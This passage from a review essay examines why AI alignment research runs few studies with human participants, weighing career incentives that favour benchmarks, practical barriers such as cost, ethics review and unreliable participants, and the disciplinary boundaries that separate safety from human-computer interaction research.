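The result has held up well. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original, which made laboratories always use their starting rate of replication instead of the rate they had inherited. With the error corrected, effort still collapsed. Replication first rose to nearly 100 per cent of studies after about 730,000 rounds, because careless replications were easy to publish, and then declined as careless new findings became more rewarding.

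Applying the model to alignment means replacing effort with the time a method takes per paper. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, give the general conditions. There must be bottlenecks in hiring and promotion, and success in passing them must depend on numbers that researchers can inflate. Methods must also pass from one generation to the next, which seems likely in alignment, since a supervisor who has only built benchmarks will find it hard to teach a student to run a trial. But a benchmark is a different kind of study from a trial, and may be a very careful one, whereas the fast laboratories in the simulation do the same kind of study as the others, but badly. The model can therefore explain how a quicker method spreads, but it doesn't show that the field is worse off as a result.

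The incentive to earn more credit for less work is also relevant to the human studies that do get done. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole* summarises Higginson and Munafò's model of the best career strategy for a research group. In the model, groups did best by chasing new results with small studies that had only 10 to 40 per cent power. Power is similarly low in real behavioural research. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011 and found that the average study had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, with no improvement over the period. If alignment venues accepted many more user studies but still gave credit per paper, they could expect many small ones.

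### Evidence that benchmarks carry prestige

No study in this literature measures how much credit benchmarks and user studies earn in alignment research relative to the work they require. The evidence comes mostly from machine learning as a whole, and it concerns what researchers admire and reuse.

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS and recorded what their authors presented as merits. They identified 59 values, of which the most common were performance and generalisation (doing well on new data). Only 15 per cent of the papers explained how the project met a social need. They also found that these papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities.

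Birhane and colleagues looked only at successful papers, so their study does not show that good scores bring recognition, although a young researcher could reasonably conclude this from reading such papers. If rarely cited papers praise performance just as often, performance does not explain why some papers succeed. The papers studied also predate ChatGPT, and few of them can have been about alignment in its present form.

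In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how concentrated dataset use is in machine learning, using data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and their datasets. They calculated the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, which here is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median research topic had a coefficient of 0.60, close to that of incomes in South Africa. After adjusting for each topic's size and age, they estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015, though the trend was weaker in language processing.

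Other counts also show that research concentrates on popular datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that, among datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular fifth or so had as many papers as all the rest together. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field, more than half of the papers that use a public dataset use at least one of that field's five most popular. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that a few datasets also dominate tests of recommendation systems.

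These figures support the premise that successful benchmarks earn a lot of credit, but they also show that most benchmarks are not very successful. Koch and colleagues traced more than half of 43,140 recorded uses to datasets from only twelve institutions, so a student elsewhere who builds a benchmark for a first paper can't count on similar reuse. They add that machine learning researchers have tended to undervalue careful dataset work compared with new algorithms, though it takes a lot of time and labour. A hastily assembled set of prompts may take four months, but a benchmark with expert-written questions and checked answers may take as long as a user study.

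The credit argument is stronger for researchers who use a benchmark than for those who make one, because users get a recognised test with almost no effort. It has probably become stronger for makers since 2021, when NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks. Benchmarks also gain prestige when companies display scores at model launches. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks companies highlight serve market positioning more than scientific measurement.

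*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives the fullest account of how benchmarks acquired this status, drawing on interviews, archives and publication data. By the mid-1980s, AI research had disappointed its funders. At DARPA, the US military's research agency, Allen Sears proposed a contest in which teams would run their programs on the same unseen data and the most accurate would win the grant. Supporters of statistical and rule-based speech recognition had argued for years without settling which approach was better. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules, and it won decisively a year later.

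Conferences later adopted the practice, and Koch and Peterson argue that leading benchmark results became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine-learning venues. The safest career choice was then to improve slightly on the best existing method. They call the outcome a monoculture. In their publication data, research on neural networks rose sharply starting in 2013, while work on other methods stayed roughly flat.

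Deep learning might have won even without the influence of benchmarks because it worked better, but *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes the two as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled, and those networks were so hard to understand that judging them in other ways became more difficult. The methods that lost ground were rival algorithms, such as decision trees and Bayesian models. Koch and Peterson's history shows that benchmarks can narrow what a field builds, but it doesn't describe an earlier period in which machine-learning researchers routinely studied users and then stopped.

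The evidence for alignment itself is thin. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the usual incentives for novelty and speed undervalue the slow work of ruling out rare disasters. None of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. This fits the view that checking earns little credit. But the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. The pilot also relied on a single coder and didn't compare benchmarks with human studies.

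### Usefulness as a rival explanation

Researchers may reuse benchmarks because they are useful, and if so, benchmarks deserve the credit they earn. Koch and colleagues accept much of this. A field has to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is good, and a common test lets people compare results. Some datasets also require resources or private data that few institutions have. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts the ethical and scientific criticisms but maintains that benchmarks drove progress, above all through ImageNet, the image-recognition test behind the 2012 breakthrough.

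This objection weakens any claim that benchmarks are prestigious only because they are fashionable. It weakens the credit argument less, because a benchmark can be very useful for comparing models and still provide no information about their users. Latour and Woolgar described demand from other researchers, who want something that helps them publish. Chatbot users have no comparable way to reward a researcher for finding out whether flattery harms them. Whether a benchmark is still the better evidence for an alignment claim depends on the claim and on the benchmark's validity.

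### Whether benchmarks displace human studies

The larger difficulty is that benchmarks could be prestigious and user studies rare without one causing the other. Most people who build benchmarks may never have considered a user study, and might write papers on training methods if benchmarks lost their appeal. Those who want to study users may already do so and publish at CHI. The share of human studies could also fall without any researcher switching topics, if the field grew mainly by recruiting people trained in machine learning. Koch and Peterson's data illustrate this possibility, since work on older algorithms lost importance because it did not grow while work on neural networks did.

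Psychologists also need publications and earn credit by the paper, yet they study people all the time. Pressure to publish can't explain the shortage of human-participant studies in alignment unless alignment researchers also have a faster alternative that their venues accept as sufficient. The credit argument depends on that acceptance but doesn't explain it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that rewards can change how people investigate a question. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, participants gathered less information when they had to compete to be first. This supports the assumption that people cut back on evidence that takes longer to collect when speed is rewarded, though a game can't show how a doctoral student chooses a thesis topic.

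Following alignment researchers over time would provide better evidence. If credit is the main obstacle, they should run more user studies once they have secure jobs, and researchers whose employers don't count papers should run more than those whose employers do. Changes in venue rules would also test this, because they change the reward for one kind of paper but leave the work much the same. A funder could help separate this explanation from the practical one by offering to pay participants in studies that would still take a researcher ten months. User studies should become more common if money was the obstacle, but if it was credit, most researchers would turn the offer down and build another benchmark.

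## The view that time, money and ethics review are the main obstacles

Some researchers want to study people but lack the resources. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues about a fully developed proposal for a neuroscience-based study of how people interact with AI. The study would have cost an estimated $300,000, and the researcher had to abandon it after losing a major grant. More credit for user studies would not have replaced that money. On the practical view, much of the shortage comes from cases like this and from many less visible ones, in which researchers never write a proposal because they would have to pay participants, spend months recruiting them and wait for ethics approval.

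### What researchers report

The most direct evidence on the question comes from Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They invited people who had attended IASEAI's 2026 conference and had either published a paper or held a senior post. They recruited others through social media and by looking up researchers who had written high-impact papers. Nobody was paid. Respondents chose their main area from four options: technical (32 people), sociotechnical, which includes psychology and human-computer interaction (26), governance (25) or normative, meaning philosophy and ethical theory (10). About seven in ten worked or studied at universities, and only seven people worked in industry.

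Respondents rated how often they did kinds of human research such as experiments, field studies and interviews, and then how far they would incorporate each kind into their work. Sociotechnical researchers scored higher on both questions than technical or governance researchers. In every area and for every kind of method, respondents gave higher ratings to what they would do than to what they did. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because one scale ran from "never" to "always" and the other from "definitely not" to "definitely". A researcher who uses interviews in one project out of four, and would definitely continue to, would show a large gap without wanting to do anything differently.

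Survey respondents also rated how severely each of twelve possible barriers had affected their ability to do human research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of access to participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about how to run human studies | 1.6 | 1.9 |
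| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Preference to leave such studies to other disciplines | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubts about fit with the research goal | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubts about robustness or usefulness | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Difficulty with ethics compliance | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Concern about acceptance at usual venues | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Concern about career opportunities | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The top four barriers are all practical, while publication and career concerns come last. These ratings count against the simple explanation that researchers avoid user studies because they expect reviewers to reject them or employers to discount them. The ratings also weaken the claim that ethics review is a main obstacle, since ethics compliance scored no higher than publication.

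Bo and colleagues also tested whether researchers valued human methods in the first place. They described four risks: programmers losing their skills, the decline of less widely spoken languages, biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, and human extinction caused by misaligned AI. For each risk, respondents rated the usefulness of some methods that involve people, such as testing whether a feature makes a human judge fairer, and some that don't, such as a benchmark. A statistical model then estimated how much more useful they found the human methods:

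advantage of human methods = 0.74 − 0.38 (if the risk is low) − 0.33 (if it lies in the future) − 0.32 (if the respondent is a technical researcher)

The starting value of 0.74 is for a sociotechnical researcher considering a serious, current risk. For a technical researcher, the advantage of human methods is 0.42 points for the same risk, 0.09 for a serious future risk such as extinction, and −0.29 for a minor future risk, which means technical researchers slightly prefer the other methods in that last case. The difference between the disciplines is statistically significant (p = .017) but is only about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Technical researchers in this sample saw less advantage in human methods but did not reject them. The result for extinction may also depend on the options listed. The human methods were working with expert red-teamers and interviewing teams that had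 deployed powerful systems. They did not include an experiment, which Irving and Askell had proposed, on whether overseers can judge a debate between AI systems.

In the interviews, some researchers described pressures that money would not remove. One said mentors opposed working with human subjects. A doctoral student whose adviser wanted better benchmark scores planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research and "shoehorn in" the questions the student cared about. Two others worked under institutions or leaders that did not recognise the value of empirical methods. A student in a theoretical group said such methods lacked prestige there. She also avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research" and conclude she was there only because of her gender.

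### What a human study costs

Bo and colleagues compare the $300,000 proposal with another interviewee's estimate that computational work costs "less than a thousand dollars per paper". Both figures are individual researchers' estimates from opposite ends of the range. The lower one can't include several months of a researcher's salary, and many user studies cost far less than $300,000. For example, paying 400 people $12 an hour for a half-hour online experiment about flattery would cost $2,400, plus the recruitment platform's fee. A university department that can pay for computing time can usually afford that.

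Costs rise steeply when the participants are specialists or the study lasts for weeks. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One, studying AI in legal work, had recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. The 16 studies discussed had a median sample of 110 people, and most teams recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

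One of the more expensive studies was a 2025 trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. It cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. In an account by one of the trial's researchers, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares this with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Good benchmarks can therefore cost as much as good trials. The researcher concludes that the main barrier is a lack of talent, especially people who can manage a study's operations. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. The account also advertises jobs at Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial with the researcher, which gives the researcher some reason to stress the need for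 staff. Still, a shortage of experienced people would fit the survey, in which respondents also complained of too few collaborators and too little knowledge of how to run such studies.

A long study may also be out of date by the time it is published. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such work can take months to plan and run. Four new frontier models came out during the $1.9 million trial. A model may also change while keeping the same name. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who had designed a cybersecurity experiment around a public model. An update then made the model refuse more requests, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version.

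Adding a model to a trial is fairly cheap if researchers do it early because, as METR notes, most of the costs are fixed once participants are in place. Adding one after the trial ends means recruiting a new group.

### How ethics review works

At a US university, an ethics board first decides how much scrutiny a study needs. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes three levels. Exempt studies, such as anonymous surveys, need only an administrative check. Expedited review is for other research with minimal risk. The full board must meet to consider riskier studies and studies of vulnerable groups. Asking adults online to compare two chatbot answers would probably qualify for one of the lighter levels, while a study of whether a chatbot worsens users' depression would probably need to go before the full board.

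Low-risk research has become easier to approve since the United States revised the Common Rule on research ethics. Kusterbeck reports on an analysis of more than 100 Department of Veterans Affairs research sites from 2016 to 2024, which found that the number of exempt studies rose by 259 per cent and the number needing continuing review fell by 44 per cent.

Ethics review can still cause severe delays. The Institute for Progress found cases in which it held up research for more than a year. In the worst case, approval took two and a half years for a study that used only stored biological samples. An independent commercial board later reviewed an anonymised description of the project and said it would almost certainly have been exempt. The board quoted a fee of $1,105 and a turnaround of about seven days. The institute is campaigning to let researchers choose their own board, and its cases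 are mostly biomedical, so they are a poor guide to the typical wait for a study of chatbot users. It also cites a review of 52 earlier studies, which found that boards varied widely in speed and judgment even when they considered identical proposals. This unpredictability is itself a problem for researchers with a fixed conference deadline.

AI studies can also involve offices other than the ethics board. Michigan State University's *Navigating the IRB Process for Generative AI Research* (2025) describes how one researcher's approval there required extensive correspondence with the board, the university's information-technology risk office and its specialists in student-record privacy. According to *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), computer-security researchers find that most boards lack the knowledge to advise on technical study designs, and some researchers outside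 the United States have no board to ask.

Companies face fewer legal requirements. *Lesson 1*, a training course from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that the Common Rule covers certain research that participating federal agencies conduct or support. Many universities choose to apply it to all their human research, whoever pays. Privately funded work at a private institution can fall outside it, as HHS says elsewhere, although other laws may still apply. AI companies can therefore often experiment on their users without an ethics board's approval. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that journals increase this advantage by routinely waiving the approval requirement for industry research. Companies can then publish experiments that independent scientists could not ethically run or repeat.

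Interviewees from industry and non-profits told Bo and colleagues that the lack of a formal ethics review process held them back, particularly from high-risk studies. A company may be comfortable testing two versions of a product but have nobody with the authority or experience to approve a study that exposes people to manipulation. One manager at a non-profit got round the problem by funding student fellowships at universities, which have ethics boards. McKee also warns that companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if these allow people to report harm, the legal language may frighten them out of doing so.

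Independent researchers have the least support, which matters in a field where people publish on forums without belonging to any institution. *Advice for independent researchers and small charities*, from the UK Research Integrity Office (UKRIO), warns that researchers without a sponsoring organisation are personally liable for how they run a study. They can get an outside ethics opinion from bodies such as the Social Research Association, but must still arrange insurance, secure data storage and an independent way to handle complaints. Most publishers require evidence of a favourable ethics opinion and typically ask about academic affiliation. The Ronin Institute's *Human Subjects Research policy* states that its independent scholars often need a board's approval to publish or obtain funding. *Human participants in research*, from the British national funder UKRI, says that a UK ethics committee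 should always review the studies with participants that UKRI funds.

The burden of ethics review also depends on what researchers ask people to do. Researchers disagree about whether paid annotators count as research participants, so a team that hires people to rate a model's answers may skip a review that it would need if it studied how those answers affected the same people. If ethics review discourages human research, it should discourage user studies more than human evaluations.

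The survey gives little reason to think that ethics review is a leading cause of the shortage. Technical researchers rated it 1.6 on average, and sociotechnical researchers rated it only 0.67, though they do more human research and so presumably deal with ethics boards more often. Unfamiliarity could explain the difference, because someone who has already written a consent form and an application can reuse most of both. If so, training or a helpful colleague would remove much of the difficulty. Researchers at organisations with no ethics board have a different problem, and the survey averages don't separate them from researchers who have access to one.

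### Fraudulent participants and borrowed answers

Researchers with funding and ethics approval still need participants who are who they claim to be. Bo and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had to recruit several times after scam respondents signed up for a study that required very specific qualifications. People who lie about their expertise are a particular threat to studies of specialists, because the pay is attractive and there are few genuine candidates to replace them.

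A newer worry is that genuine participants let a chatbot answer for them. In alignment research this could defeat the purpose of a study, because a team trying to measure human judgment of a model would partly be measuring another model's judgment. Published estimates of how often this happens range from 0 to 35 per cent, but they rely on self-report or unreliable detection software.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues directly observed AI use in study submissions on Prolific, a platform that supplies paid participants for online research. They collected chat histories and Prolific records from 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, together covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. They looked for conversations that took place during a study and in which ChatGPT supplied or materially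 contributed to an answer.

Of these workers, 68 per cent had used ChatGPT in this way at least once, but only 1 per cent of submissions were affected. That rate did not rise in more than three years. Twenty-one people produced 64 per cent of the affected submissions, and removing them would have cut the rate to 0.4 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services whose records the team did not have. It could also be lower, because the group did not include people who rarely use ChatGPT. The figure may not hold on other platforms, because Prolific is among the better ones.

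An assistance rate of 1 per cent is a minor problem for most experiments. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a rate of 10 per cent reduced a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. To keep the same chance of detecting the smaller effect, a researcher would need about 23 per cent more participants. They also cite evidence from another simulation that assistance can inflate a result, so recruiting more people does not always solve the problem.

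However, the safeguards are weak. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the affected submissions for payment, including all 60 decided cases in which the study's instructions clearly banned AI. About half of the affected submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed formats, which are usual in human evaluation but which Prolific's detector does not check. A careful team therefore has to spend time screening participants, which adds a little to the cost of every study.

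### What a lack of time means

Practical obstacles explain well why researchers of every kind do less human research than they say they would like, but they explain much less well why technical researchers do less than sociotechnical ones. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines on any of the resource barriers. Technical researchers rated lack of funding at 2.1 and lack of participants at 2.0, while sociotechnical researchers rated them at 2.2 and 2.0. Obstacles that both groups share can't account for a difference in behaviour unless one group has learned to overcome them or is more motivated to. The two groups did differ in their uncertainty about methods (1.9 against 0.87) and their preference for existing data (1.7 against 0.71).

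One weakness of this comparison is that respondents rated the barriers only if they felt the question applied to them, and people notice a lack of funding mainly when they try to do something expensive. A sociotechnical researcher who runs three studies a year and wants to run five may rate funding as high a barrier as a technical researcher who has never been able to afford a study.

Lack of time, the highest-rated barrier, is also the hardest to interpret. Most respondents spent their time on research, so choosing this barrier may reflect which research they prioritized. A technical researcher who has no time for a ten-month user study may have time for two benchmarks. One interviewee described a colleague in large-scale human research who wanted to go back to benchmarks because a few months' work gave a good result "and then it's done". That colleague might well have chosen "lack of time"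 on the survey, but wanted to go back because benchmarks gave results sooner.

The credit argument predicts a high rating for time and a low one for publication, since it holds even if reviewers treat user studies and benchmarks alike. If they do, researchers have no special reason to worry about "acceptance to your typical publication venues", as the survey question was worded. The low rating therefore counts more against the idea that researchers fear hostile reviewers than against the idea that careers reward speed.

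An average can also hide a small group under heavy pressure. If 23 per cent of respondents had rated career concerns at 4 and everyone else at 0, the mean would have been 0.92, almost exactly what Bo and colleagues found. They note that these pressures can be acute for some people, and that such obstacles weigh most on junior researchers, who depend on their advisers for access and approval. Students made up only 29 per cent of the sample.

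Researchers who think human studies are a waste of time had little reason to complete an unpaid survey about them, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the most sceptical are probably missing from the interviews. Those who did take part may already have accepted the harm to their careers, so the obstacles they still notice are money and time. Self-reports can also miss incentives that shaped which studies a researcher considered in the first place. A student whose adviser has only ever suggested benchmark projects may never have thought of doing a user study, and so could truthfully report that concern about publication had never stopped them from running one.

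Giving researchers more time without changing the rewards would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a university freed a random selection of its alignment researchers from teaching for a year and let them use the time as they liked. If they simply lacked time, some of them should start the user studies they said they wanted to do. If they lacked time for user studies because benchmarks earn more credit per month, they should mostly build more benchmarks. Hiring a study manager to recruit participants and handle ethics applications would be less informative, because it would shorten user studies and so raise the credit they earn per month, whichever explanation is right.

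Researchers could also study unpublished projects through grant applications and ethics boards' files, which would show how many human studies alignment researchers planned, how long approval took and how many studies they abandoned. Many abandoned plans would suggest practical obstacles. Very few plans in the first place would suggest that something had discouraged researchers before cost or approval became an issue, though some people give up on an expensive idea without writing anything down.

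The change in the Common Rule makes it possible to test the ethics review part of this view without a new experiment. The revised rule made low-risk research easier to start, and US researchers generally had to follow it for studies that began on or after January 21, 2019. If review had been holding back many studies, the share of AI papers with new human data should have risen faster after that date at US universities than at universities in countries whose rules stayed the same.

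## The view that the field's boundaries exclude human studies

Technical and sociotechnical researchers report similar shortages of money and participants, yet technical researchers do less human research. The credit argument explains this difference only if machine-learning venues accept a benchmark as sufficient evidence. On a third view, they accept it because alignment researchers have come to think of their science as the study of models. These researchers may respect an experiment on chatbot users and still regard it as human-computer interaction or psychology. The experimenters then submit to other venues, with different reviewers, and apply to different funders.

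### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, proposed studying how people distinguish science from non-science in practice. Philosophers had long looked for a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that some observation could in principle refute a scientific theory. By the early 1980s, many scholars thought the search had failed, because some non-scientific fields had the proposed features and some sciences lacked them. Yet people still made the distinction every day when schools taught chemistry but not alchemy, or when the US National Science Foundation funded some physicists but no psychics.

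He found that scientists who address the public or politicians often describe science by contrasting it with a rival, and choose the features that make science look better. They do this for three purposes.

The first reason to draw a field's boundaries is to expand into territory that others hold. John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted more public money and teaching posts for scientists, but the Church and the engineers both stood in his way. He described science as empirical and useful when he argued against the Church, and he backed a proposal to have the nation pray for one hospital and compare its death rates before and after. When he argued against the engineers, whom many Britons credited with the Industrial Revolution, he described science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake.

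Scientists also use boundary-work to keep authority for themselves by expelling competitors. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Their leader, George Combe, invited the public to check this for themselves, while his opponents insisted that only trained experts could judge. The opponents won, and Combe could not obtain the university's chair of logic or form a phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychologists took up some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe to the scientific community.

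The third purpose Gieryn identifies is to protect scientists' autonomy. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether open publication was helping the Soviet military. The panel separated basic research at universities from technology, and blamed the leaks mainly on equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. On that account, the government had little reason to restrict scientific papers. But when the panel argued for more funding, it stressed how much basic research had contributed to military and civilian technology.

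Phrenology is an imperfect precedent because nobody accuses user studies of being pseudoscience. A chapter of Gieryn's *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998) describes a closer one, in which the US Congress twice drew a line between natural and social science. Gieryn had already suggested in 1983 that disciplines and specialties use the same rhetoric against one another. He also denied that people who use this rhetoric act in bad faith. Tyndall, for example, could call science both practical and pure because it is both. Similarly, an alignment researcher can sincerely believe that user studies belong elsewhere and still benefit from having fewer competitors for the field's money and jobs.

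### Habits of work

Researchers can also learn a boundary from daily practice, without anyone arguing for it. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in very large collaborations and spent much of their time studying the errors and limits of their detector. The biologists worked in small laboratories and tended to respond to a failed experiment by varying the procedure until it worked, rather than investigating the failure. Knorr Cetina used the term "epistemic culture" for the combination of equipment, routines and social arrangements through which a field comes to know things.

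Koch and Peterson's history of benchmarking fits this view well. A student who learns that progress means a better score on shared data will probably approach questions about people the same way. If asked whether an explanation helps users, the student may look for a score that stands for helpfulness before thinking of recruiting participants.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed something similar in American AI laboratories in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The engineers were building expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reported that they described their work as writing code and building systems. She also saw them spend a lot of time in meetings, answering messages, teaching and keeping the laboratory running, but they tended not to count these social tasks as real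 work. Forsythe argued that they carried this omission into their programs. In her account, when they interviewed a specialist, they recorded individual reasoning and left out much of the talking and negotiating that the specialist's work involved.

In a later essay, Forsythe described software developers who thought that observing and interviewing users was common sense and needed no training. A team with that attitude would have no reason to bring in someone skilled at this work, so its user studies would be weak as well as few.

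Forsythe studied a small number of laboratories that built a kind of system few people build today. Her work shows how engineers can leave people out without deciding to, but it can't establish that alignment researchers do this. Interviews by Bo and colleagues offer more recent support, with some researchers describing advisers and colleagues who looked down on human studies.

### What counts as alignment

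Researchers' definitions of alignment differ widely in where they place user studies. Navaie calls alignment "the technical problem" of keeping highly capable systems compatible with human values, and treats it as part of a wider safety effort that also covers organisations and standards. Navaie's planned survey of alignment papers accordingly draws on four areas: reinforcement learning from human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, research into the internal workings of models, and robustness. None of these is specifically for user studies, so a trial of how a chatbot affects people would be included only if it fit one of the four areas.

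A broader definition, by Terry and colleagues, covers how to make an AI produce the intended outcomes "without additional undesirable side effects", including effects on individuals and society. Under this definition, a chatbot that made its users more stubborn would be an alignment failure. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simpler criterion that safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that don't fit this criterion.

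Researchers readily count reinforcement learning from human feedback as alignment research although it depends on paid raters, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the field's boundary simply excludes work with human participants. If a developer recruited the same raters, gave them the finished model for a month and measured whether they became more sure of their opinions, many researchers would call the project psychology or human-computer interaction. Yet the developer would again be finding people online, paying them and showing them a model's answers. The classification seems to depend on whether the result describes the model or the person.

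Alignment researchers use human judgment as an instrument but have not adopted the study of it. In this respect, they resemble the physiological psychologists who adopted some of phrenology's ideas without accepting its practitioners.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides more examples in its separate lists of the risks and remedies that researchers study in AI safety and in AI ethics. The table pairs entries from the two lists that concern the same people or situation.

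| Situation | On the safety list | On the ethics list |
|---|---|---|
| People rate answers for training | Learning preferences from human feedback | Working conditions of crowdworkers |
| People talk to an agreeable chatbot | Sycophancy | Emotional over-reliance |
| People depend on a system they can't see inside | Lack of interpretability | Explanations that people can't understand or act on |

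In each row the safety entry describes the model or its training, and the ethics entry describes what happens to people. The two authors wrote the lists themselves, and one of them assigned papers to categories from titles and abstracts, so the pattern partly reflects their judgment. They also found that researchers in both fields recognise a need for explanations that help people trust a system to the right degree. Only a test on people can fully check whether an explanation does this.

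The field a study is assigned to can affect who reads it and who reviews it. Suppose a team has finished a trial of whether a flattering chatbot makes people worse at settling quarrels. At CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, the team could expect reviewers who know how to assess recruitment and questionnaires, but the people who train models might never see the paper. Those people would be more likely to see it at a machine-learning conference, though the reviewers there might never have run such a trial. In *SPHERE*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 39 systems in which people use language models, drawn from papers at language-processing and human-computer interaction venues. They conclude that standard practice in language processing is better suited to measuring models with automated scores, whereas human-computer interaction researchers pay more attention to whether a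 test matters to the people concerned.

Funding may also depend on the label. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and Transformer's main backer, has put more than $205 million into groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. A small circle of like-minded donors pays for many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. When so few funders support a field, their view of what belongs in it matters a great deal. The total doesn't show how they treat proposals for user studies, and a funder could decide to support more of them at any time.

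### How separate the communities are

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues studied how people learn what AI safety is about. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, whose members draw on effective altruism and concern about human extinction. The community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In their opening illustration, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and keeps reading the forums' safety research in the evenings.

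A student who follows this path could learn which problems count as safety problems long before submitting a paper, so the path is a plausible source of the boundary. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and did not explore parallel ones in depth, so their analysis can't show that this community does fewer human studies than others, or that its culture is the reason. Critics also have boundaries of their own. The study appeared in a special issue whose editors, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, contend that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology constrain the content of mainstream computer science publications.

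The main quantitative evidence is in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, in which Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom. They used keywords to classify papers as "pure" safety if they had only safety terms and "pure" ethics if they had only ethics terms, while 9.5 per cent of papers had both. They classified the 4,564 authors with at least two papers the same way. Among these authors, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field, a tendency network researchers call homophily. If the pure authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

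The 83.1 per cent figure describes the two ends of the field better than the whole, because it leaves out much of the middle. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 per cent of those authors as mixed, and their percentages for safety, for ethics and for both together are consistent only if collaborations with mixed authors are excluded. The 51 per cent does not prove integration, since a few stray keywords can make an author mixed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue more generally, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, that a simple division into two camps is a poor model of how people think about AI.

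Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connections between the fields are fragile, with 5 per cent of papers responsible for more than 85 per cent of them. Their detailed results, however, are for authors rather than papers. The 5 per cent of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 86.4 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, because a few very prolific authors connect the whole network, not just these two fields. The distance between researchers is better evidence of a divide, since only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling.

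The study has a more basic limitation as evidence for the boundary view, because it covers no human-computer interaction conference and compares safety with ethics rather than studies of models with studies of people. An ethics paper can report only benchmark scores, without studying people. Co-authorship data also can't show why two groups are separate. People write papers with colleagues, former supervisors and friends, so two groups that had never heard of each other would look much like two that refused to cooperate. Citation data would show whose work researchers acknowledge, but not why they ignore the rest.

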